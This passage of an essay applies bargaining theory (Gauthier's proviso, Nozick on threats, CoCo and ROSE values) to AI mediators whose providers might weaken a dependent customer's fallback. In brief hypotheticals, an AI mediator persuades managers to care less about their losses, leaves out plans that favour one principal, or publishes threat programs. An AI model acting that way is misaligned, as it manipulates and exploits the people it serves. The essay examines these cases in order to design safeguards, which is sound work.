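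Buchanan doesn't assume that the natural distribution is equal or fair. If some people are much stronger than others, the resulting contract could even be slavery, in which the weak work for the strong in return for slightly more than bare subsistence. He wanted to explain how rights could emerge among self-interested people, and he denied that accepting the status quo as a starting point meant defending it.

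His approach corresponds to using the present fallback as the baseline. A provider that has lowered A's fallback to 10 would start bargaining from 10, even though it caused the drop.

His strongest argument for starting there is about consent. If someone proposed that everyone keep what they produce, a person who lives well by taking from others could lose by this and would refuse. The provider is in the same position. It can collect 60 when A's baseline is 10 but only 40 when the baseline is 30, so it won't agree to restore the old baseline unless forced to.

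*Exchanges with and without the sword* discusses this view's uncomfortable implication that abolishing slavery would seem to require the slaveowners' consent. It argues that Buchanan could have avoided this by adding a right of exit to his theory. Such a right would matter enormously to a slave, but it does less for a customer like A, whose alternatives somebody has already damaged, because A is free to leave and would get only 10 by doing so.

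In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argues that the effects of past harm should be removed before bargaining begins, so that nobody brings to the bargain an advantage gained by making others worse off. He rejects Buchanan's starting point and also John Harsanyi's, which uses the threats that the parties could make against each other. A mediator that threatens to harm anyone who stays out would be in a strong position under Harsanyi's approach.

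He called this condition the *proviso*, after John Locke's view that people who take land or goods from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others. As quoted in *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth, 1988), it "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction which worsens the situation of another". Whether I have made you worse off depends on what you could have expected "in my absence".

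For a provider and its customers, that comes close to the no-AI estimate. A provider that takes a fee from A is better off than it would be without A. If A also ends up with less than it would have had without the provider, the provider has broken the proviso.

The proviso also helps settle whether a blocked improvement counts as a loss. Lehning notes that Gauthier distinguishes making someone worse off from failing to make them better off, and forbids only the former. The new scheduling service would have opened without the provider, so a provider that blocks it makes A worse off. A provider that declines to teach the dairy's managers how to plan only fails to make them better off, as long as they would have been no more skilled without the provider.

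Gauthier also requires full compensation for harm, so that the victim has no net loss. This supports adding back the whole 20 that A lost, but it wouldn't entitle A to a share of what the provider earned by closing the broker.

The proviso doesn't rule out all harm. In one of Gauthier's examples, a person who fishes upstream dumps waste in the river and kills many of the fish downstream. This doesn't violate the proviso, because the polluter would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream. A provider that damages the alternatives of firms it never deals with could use the same excuse. But once the provider signs up one of those firms and charges more because the firm's alternatives are poor, it profits from the damage.

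### Problems with imagining the provider away

Gauthier judges whether someone has made people worse off by comparing their position with what it would be in that person's absence. Hubin and Lambeth find several weaknesses in this test. They describe a cruel slaveowner whose only neighbour is an even crueller one. If the neighbour would otherwise have owned the same slaves, they are better off with the first owner, so by Gauthier's test he hasn't made them worse off.

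A provider could make the same argument if, without it, a rival would have signed up A and lowered A's fallback to 5. An estimate that removes only this provider would then give A a baseline of 5. The estimate must also exclude degradation by other providers, so the table assumes that no AI mediator existed.

Hubin and Lambeth also point out that Gauthier doesn't specify how long an absence to imagine. The length makes a large difference for a dependent customer. The dairy would clear 25,000 euros a month, its present fallback, if the provider vanished this morning, but about 40,000 if the provider had never existed. So for a short absence, Gauthier's rule gives the same result as Buchanan's.

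A baseline that assumes the mediator has long been absent can demand too much of its provider. Suppose freight brokers close because the mediator is cheaper and better. The dairy's fallback gets worse, and the no-AI estimate would make the provider compensate the dairy for the effects of honest competition. Adding back only the losses caused by wrongful acts would avoid this, but then the contract has to define which acts are wrongful.

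Gauthier's proviso makes an exception that allows people to harm others where this is necessary to avoid a loss of their own. Such an exception could be useful when outside events make a frozen baseline impossible to meet, because it would excuse the provider from subsidising A and B indefinitely. But Gauthier sets no limit on it, and Hubin and Lambeth also object that someone could impose a huge loss on another person to avoid a tiny one. They think the harm should have to be proportionate.

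They also warn that measuring people's positions by how well their desires are satisfied gives strange results if someone can manipulate those desires. A mediator that talks to its principals every day could leave the baseline alone and persuade the dairy's managers to care less about what they are losing. An invariant baseline therefore needs a measure of benefit that the mediator can't change either, such as euros a month, even though money leaves out some of what people value.

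Gauthier replies to Buchanan that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and survives only through ideology, historical accident or unequal technology. That may be true where the people who lost out can disrupt the arrangement, as slaves can by revolting. But a dependent dairy can do little to its provider except leave, and it would lose more than the provider by leaving. Stability alone therefore gives providers little reason to respect the proviso, and someone has to enforce it.

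### Threats, offers and the price of staying

The same choice of baseline decides whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick classed a proposal as a threat if it would make someone worse off than the "normal or natural or expected course of events" would, and as an offer if not.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". The robber threatens a person who would otherwise be safe, while the company may be offering a cure to someone who would otherwise die.

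"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day, and who one day promises not to if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

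Dependence can reverse this result. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for 20 dollars one day demands an unpleasant favour as well. Morally, he shouldn't supply the drug at all, so by that standard he is offering something extra. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement and has come to rely on it, so Nozick calls the proposal a threat.

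Suppose the dairy's provider raises its fee and says it will end the service unless the dairy pays. This is an offer relative to the dairy's present fallback, as long as the dairy still gains by staying, but a threat relative to another year at the old price.

Harry Frankfurt objected that every price rise would then be a threat. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) describes his alternative, the "subtraction baseline", which removes the proposer's intervention from the course of events. As with Gauthier's proviso, the result depends on how much we remove. The dairy has its old contract if we remove only the new price, but it has its planners if we remove the provider's whole history.

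Zimmerman argues that a price rise is merely unattractive if the buyer can get a better price elsewhere. By that standard, the same increase could be merely unattractive to a new buyer with several good alternatives but coercive to one that has grown dependent on the seller over two years.

What the proposer did to the alternatives also matters. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, Zimmerman thinks even an offer can coerce if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from something better, such as an employer who offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking for work elsewhere. This supports counting blocked improvements, because a provider that stops a new scheduling service and then offers the dairy a contract is acting much like that employer.

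Joel Feinberg went further, arguing that an offer can be coercive if every alternative to accepting it is unacceptable, even when the proposer did nothing to cause this. None of the five baselines follows from that idea. A rule built on it would protect the dairy from a provider that exploited an unrelated bankruptcy, but it would have to set a minimum based on the dairy's needs, and it wouldn't help a firm whose fallback was poor but tolerable.

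Letting the principal choose the baseline isn't a solution either. Michael Gorr proposed that the recipient's preferences should always determine the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so a power company's ordinary warning that it will cut off people who don't pay would count as coercive.

Alan Wertheimer instead set the baseline by people's rights. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, and it is coercive only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Zimmerman objects that such definitions turn a question about freedom into one about prior rights, which people may dispute just as fiercely.

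Somebody would first have to decide whether the dairy has a right to its old price, to its records in a usable format or to a year's notice. The two firms and the provider could settle this by writing such rights into the contract before the dairy becomes dependent. That would give the dairy something close to a frozen baseline, but the provider would still need a reason to honour it once the planners are gone.

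## Division rules that give the fallback less weight

Even with a perfect baseline, a weaker fallback can reduce A's share of the surplus, as it does under an equal split. Principals who can't protect their fallbacks could choose a division rule that depends less on fallbacks.

### Three division rules

A's *ideal payoff*, $m_A$, is the most that A could get while B still gets its fallback. B's ideal payoff, $m_B$, is the most that B could get while A still gets its own. Each of these rules picks payoffs $a$ and $b$ from the efficient outcomes, where neither principal can gain unless the other loses:

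- *Split-the-surplus* gives both principals the same gain over their fallbacks: $a - d_A = b - d_B$.
- *Equal sacrifice* leaves both equally far below their ideal payoffs: $m_A - a = m_B - b$.
- *Kalai-Smorodinsky*, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, makes gains proportional to the best possible gains: $(a - d_A)/(m_A - d_A) = (b - d_B)/(m_B - d_B)$.

All three rules give each principal at least its fallback. Under equal sacrifice, though, A's fallback matters only because it limits how much B could get.

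Suppose A and B are governments that can't pay each other, and the efficient outcomes lie on the curve $a^2 + b^2 = 100^2$. The better off one government is, the more the other has to give up to help it further. If both fallbacks are 40, each government's ideal payoff is 91.7. If A's fallback drops to 0, B's ideal payoff rises only to 100.

| Rule | Both fallbacks at 40 (A / B) | A's fallback at 0 (A / B) |
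|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 70.7 / 70.7 | 47.8 / 87.8 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 70.7 / 70.7 | 60.5 / 79.6 |
| Equal sacrifice | 70.7 / 70.7 | 66.4 / 74.8 |

Without its fallback, A is 22.9 worse off under split-the-surplus but only 4.3 worse off under equal sacrifice. B gains 17.1 under split-the-surplus, 8.9 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 4.1 under equal sacrifice. If B had to give up 10 to wipe out A's fallback, it would do so only under split-the-surplus.

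B would still gain from smaller, less costly reductions under every rule. With the earlier cost function, $g^2/40$, B would lower A's fallback by about 9 under split-the-surplus, 6 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 4 under equal sacrifice.

Equal sacrifice also gives a biased mediator something new to manipulate, a principal's ideal payoff. Suppose the mediator left out the plans that are best for A, so that A's ideal payoff fell from 91.7 to 81.7. Even with its fallback at 40, A would then get 65.5, slightly less than it would get if it lost its whole fallback instead. Split-the-surplus would still give A 70.7.

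### When the principals can pay each other

The three rules give identical results when principals can transfer value one for one. Suppose A and B share 100, with fallbacks of 10 and 30 and ideal payoffs of 70 and 90. Split-the-surplus adds 30 to each fallback, and equal sacrifice subtracts 30 from each ideal payoff, so both rules give A 40 and B 60. Each principal's best possible gain is 60, so Kalai-Smorodinsky also gives each a gain of 30.

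On the curve, taking 40 from A's fallback added only 8.3 to B's ideal payoff. Here, each unit taken from A's fallback adds a full unit to B's ideal payoff, so A loses as much under equal sacrifice as under split-the-surplus. Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions coincide once the players can make side payments.

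Choosing a different rule from this list therefore doesn't help a dairy and a haulier that settle in euros, but it could help governments that bargain over things they won't trade for cash. Changing the rule can't restrain a provider that takes the whole surplus as its fee, because that leaves nothing to divide.

### Arming before dividing

A rule that gives fallbacks less weight can benefit both sides if each would otherwise spend resources to improve its position. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two sides that contest a piece of land. Each side first divides its human capital between productive labour and "guns", which could also stand for spending on lawyers. The two sides then divide the land by a rule they knew in advance.

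If the two sides fought instead of dividing the contested land, the winner would take all of it, and having more guns would improve a side's chance of winning. Each side's fallback is what it would expect to get from that fight. A gun therefore usually strengthens its owner's fallback and weakens the rival's, but it also leaves less labour to work the land. Both sides prefer a division to a gamble on winning everything because extra land is worth less to a side that already has plenty.

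When the two sides are identical, they buy the most guns under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, with Kalai-Smorodinsky in between. Their payoffs follow the opposite order. For example, suppose each side has 100 units of human capital and no land of its own, and they contest 200 units of land. A side's output is the square root of its land times its labour, and its chance of winning a fight equals its share of all the guns. The model then gives these results for each side:

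| Rule | Guns | Labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 45 | 55 | 74 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 35 | 65 | 81 |
| Equal sacrifice | 27 | 73 | 86 |
| Neither side arms | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Both sides get half the land in every row, so the guns cancel out and only the lost labour remains.

The rules differ in how much extra land another gun would win. Under split-the-surplus, the owner gets the whole benefit of a stronger claim, while the surplus that both sides share shrinks. Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps its owner only by reducing the rival's ideal payoff, and it reduces the owner's ideal payoff too. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against making threats may do real good even among countries that keep arming.

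The ranking can fail when the two sides are very different or the contested land matters little. In Anbarci and colleagues' numerical examples, equal sacrifice stopped being better for both sides only when the differences were substantial. Even then, neither of the other rules was ever best for both sides.

Usually only the provider can weaken a dependent customer's alternatives, and not the reverse, so the provider has no arms race to escape and little reason to accept a rule that gives fallbacks less weight. B also has little reason to accept one in the curved example once A's fallback has dropped to 0, because switching from split-the-surplus to equal sacrifice would leave B with 13 less. While both fallbacks are at 40, every rule gives B 70.7, so B loses nothing by agreeing to equal sacrifice unless it already plans to weaken A's fallback.

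### Rewarding the ability to harm

Some division rules instead reward a party for harm that it could do. In the *variable-threat* model that John Nash proposed in 1953, each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the bargaining solution then takes the resulting payoffs as its disagreement point. Each party therefore chooses its threat for the effect on the deal, even if it would hate to carry the threat out.

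*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a formula for the result when players can pay each other. The *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, of player 1 is

$$\tfrac12 \max(u_1+u_2) + \tfrac12\, v(u_1-u_2).$$

The first term is half of the most the players can earn together. In the second term, $v$ is the value of an imaginary contest in which player 1 tries to get as far ahead of player 2 as possible and player 2 tries to keep that lead as small as possible. Player 2 gets the rest of the joint maximum.

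Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100. They would earn the most together, $680, if vendor 1 went to the beach and vendor 2 went to the airport. In the imaginary contest, both go to the beach and vendor 1 finishes $200 ahead. The CoCo value gives each vendor half of the $680, then moves half of the $200 lead from vendor 2 to vendor 1, so vendor 1 gets $440 and vendor 2 gets $240.

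Now suppose vendor 2 finds a free way to spoil 200 dollars of vendor 1's sales, wherever vendor 1 goes. The lead in the contest drops to zero, so each vendor gets 340 dollars, and vendor 2 gains 100 without spoiling any sales. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) define a similar value for any number of players, and it also reflects the players' ability to threaten one another.

Diffractor (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, says in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that it is "a terrible idea" to automatically adopt a rule that encourages players to invent nastier threats. A mediator that used the CoCo value would give each principal a reason to acquire ways of hurting the others. The provider would have the same reason if it were one of the players.

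Kalai and Kalai derive the value from five axioms, one of which is that an extra option can never reduce a player's payoff. They argue that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing more options, since this can raise the total payoff. But the axiom also covers options that only do damage. Diffractor's follow-up, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, identifies this axiom as the one to drop. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, a driver whose car can't turn does well because the other driver has to swerve. Adding a steering wheel would let the other driver demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option would reduce the first driver's payoff.

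An experiment suggests that being able to harm the other side doesn't always get a bargainer a better deal. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) had pairs of people bargain online over 100 tokens for up to a minute. If the talks failed, each player normally got a fixed fallback. In some versions, one player could then wipe out the other's fallback, but doing so cut that player's own fallback to 9 tokens.

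When the holder of this "nuclear option" had a fallback of 30 and the other player had 60, an equal split of the surplus would give the holder 35. If the holder could commit to using the option, the fallbacks would become 9 and 0, and the same rule would give the holder 54.5. In the experiment, holders earned no more overall than players in the same role without the option. The other players earned considerably less, and total payoffs fell by more than 3% in the main version. The option mostly led to extra deals in cases where the two players' combined payoff would have been higher without a deal, and a few holders used it.

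These holders could not commit themselves in advance, and 85% never used the option. A provider could make a much more credible threat by publishing the program its mediator will run, as with the mediators that punish outsiders. The experiment therefore doesn't show that threats from AI systems would fail.

The games without a nuclear option are also somewhat reassuring. When the fallbacks were 30 and 60, the player with 30 usually got almost the whole surplus of 10, for a split of about 40 to 60. All three division rules would have given that player 35. The result is closer to the outside option principle, although Heinicke and colleagues suggest it may reflect a dislike of inequality.

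### Rules that resist threats

Diffractor's first alternative is to accept a disagreement point only if it is a *correlated equilibrium*, which is a joint plan, possibly using a shared random signal, that neither player would gain by abandoning alone. If spoiling sales cost vendor 2 even one dollar, it couldn't be part of such a plan, and the vendors would go back to 440 and 240.

Like the earlier test for degradation, this rule doesn't catch a harmful act that is profitable on its own, such as dropping an expensive export tool. It also can't restore an alternative that is already gone, such as a freight broker that has closed. Diffractor acknowledges that a game can have many correlated equilibria and that it isn't clear how to choose a fair one. A commenter adds that an agent free to choose its whole policy may carry out a threat even when doing so hurts the agent itself, so ignoring the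 threat as a bluff could be a mistake.

A later proposal on LessWrong, the *ROSE value* (for "random-order surplus extraction"), replaces the contest in the CoCo formula. One player, chosen at random, commits to an action first and assumes that the other will reply with whatever is best for itself. The first player then pays the other just enough to choose the reply that gives the highest total instead. The most that player 1 can extract this way is

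$$S_1 = \max_{x_1}\left[\max_{x_2}(u_1+u_2) - \max_{x_2} u_2\right],$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the players' actions. The player who moves second keeps whatever else the best joint plan is worth. Averaging over both orders gives player 1

$$\tfrac12\max(u_1+u_2) + \tfrac12(S_1 - S_2).$$

If vendor 1 goes first, it takes the beach. Vendor 2 could earn 100 there or 80 at the airport, so vendor 1 pays it 20 to go to the airport and keeps 580. If vendor 2 goes first, it takes the beach and pays 60 for vendor 1 to go to the airport, keeping 140 of its 200. Vendor 1 then gets the remaining 540 of the joint maximum. Averaged over the two orders, vendor 1 gets 560 and vendor 2 gets 120.

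The rule's main advantage is that a player gains nothing from a button that destroys part of the other's payoff wherever they sell. Spoiling 200 dollars of vendor 1's sales at every location reduces what vendor 1 could earn alone by as much as it reduces the total, so vendor 2 can't extract more. But if vendor 2 could ruin vendor 1's sales only when both are at the beach, vendor 1 would go to the airport without being paid to, and vendor 2 could extract 200 dollars instead of 140.

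| What vendor 2 can do | CoCo value (1 / 2) | ROSE value (1 / 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 440 / 240 | 560 / 120 |
| Spoil 200 of vendor 1's sales anywhere | 340 / 340 | 560 / 120 |
| Ruin vendor 1's sales if both are at the beach | 360 / 320 | 530 / 150 |

The proposal's author acknowledges that it is vulnerable to *conditional* threats, which make some of the other player's choices worse and leave the rest unchanged. A player who makes such threats gains less than under the CoCo value, but still gains. One commenter notes that these threats are also hard to distinguish from conditional rewards.

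This is a serious problem for an AI mediator, because degrading a fallback makes leaving worse without making staying worse. In a simple sale, the ROSE price is halfway between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. If those limits are 5 and 13 dollars, the price is 9. If the buyer's alternative then gets 4 dollars worse, the buyer will pay up to 17 and the price rises to 11. The seller gains half of what the buyer's fallback lost, just as under an equal split.

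Where the parties can't pay each other, the ROSE value works like equal sacrifice, except that it weights each sacrifice by the rate at which the parties can trade benefits at that point. In the curved example, it gives A 63.9 after A's fallback drops to 0, which is between the amounts A gets under Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal sacrifice. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, which leaves the parties to argue over which one to use. The author also hasn't proved that a solution always exists without payments.

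Another commenter describes a baker who has already baked a loaf and has no other use for it. The ROSE value gives the baker about one cent, whatever the ingredients cost. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before baking. A provider would likewise need an agreement before paying to develop a mediator.

### Refusing unfair terms

A principal can also discourage degradation by sometimes refusing the terms that result from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, gives such a policy for dividing 10 dollars in the ultimatum game, the take-it-or-leave-it bargain described earlier. A responder who thinks 5 each is fair should accept an offer of 4 with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer, who keeps 6 if the responder accepts, then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, which is less than an even split would bring. The responder still accepts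 most of the time, so an honest disagreement about fairness doesn't always ruin the deal.

In the original fee example, the provider charges 40 while A's fallback is 30, and can charge 60 after spending 10 to lower the fallback to 10. If the probability that A accepts the higher fee is below 2/3, the provider expects less than 40 from it and would rather charge the old fee. Degradation is unprofitable at any probability below 5/6, because the provider also has to recover the 10 it spent.

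A loses nothing by refusing a fee of 60, since paying it would leave A with exactly its fallback. But the provider can make refusal costly by asking for less. At a fee of 50, A keeps 20 and should accept with a probability just below 0.8. Each refusal then costs A 10, or 20 if its fallback had fallen to 0. A poorer fallback makes refusal more costly, so the provider is less likely to believe that A will refuse. A therefore needs to make its policy credible before it becomes dependent.

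A also has to know what the provider earns and what fee would be fair. If A thought 30 was fair, it would refuse an honest fee of 40 more than a quarter of the time. If the provider closes a freight broker that a thousand customers rely on, one customer's refusals hardly affect whether the closure is profitable, so each customer would rather accept the higher fee and let others refuse.

AI agents might be able to commit to refusal policies more credibly than people can, but the provider's system might be able to do so too. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes agents that commit to bargaining programs, sometimes before they know what the other side has committed to. If their final demands are incompatible, each falls back on its outside option. The model doesn't assume that the agents predict each other well enough to avoid this. An agent may even avoid learning about the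 other's commitments so that the other gains nothing by committing first, but this is risky if both do it. If A has committed to pay no more than 40 and the provider has committed to accept no less than 60, A gets its fallback of 10 and the provider gets nothing.
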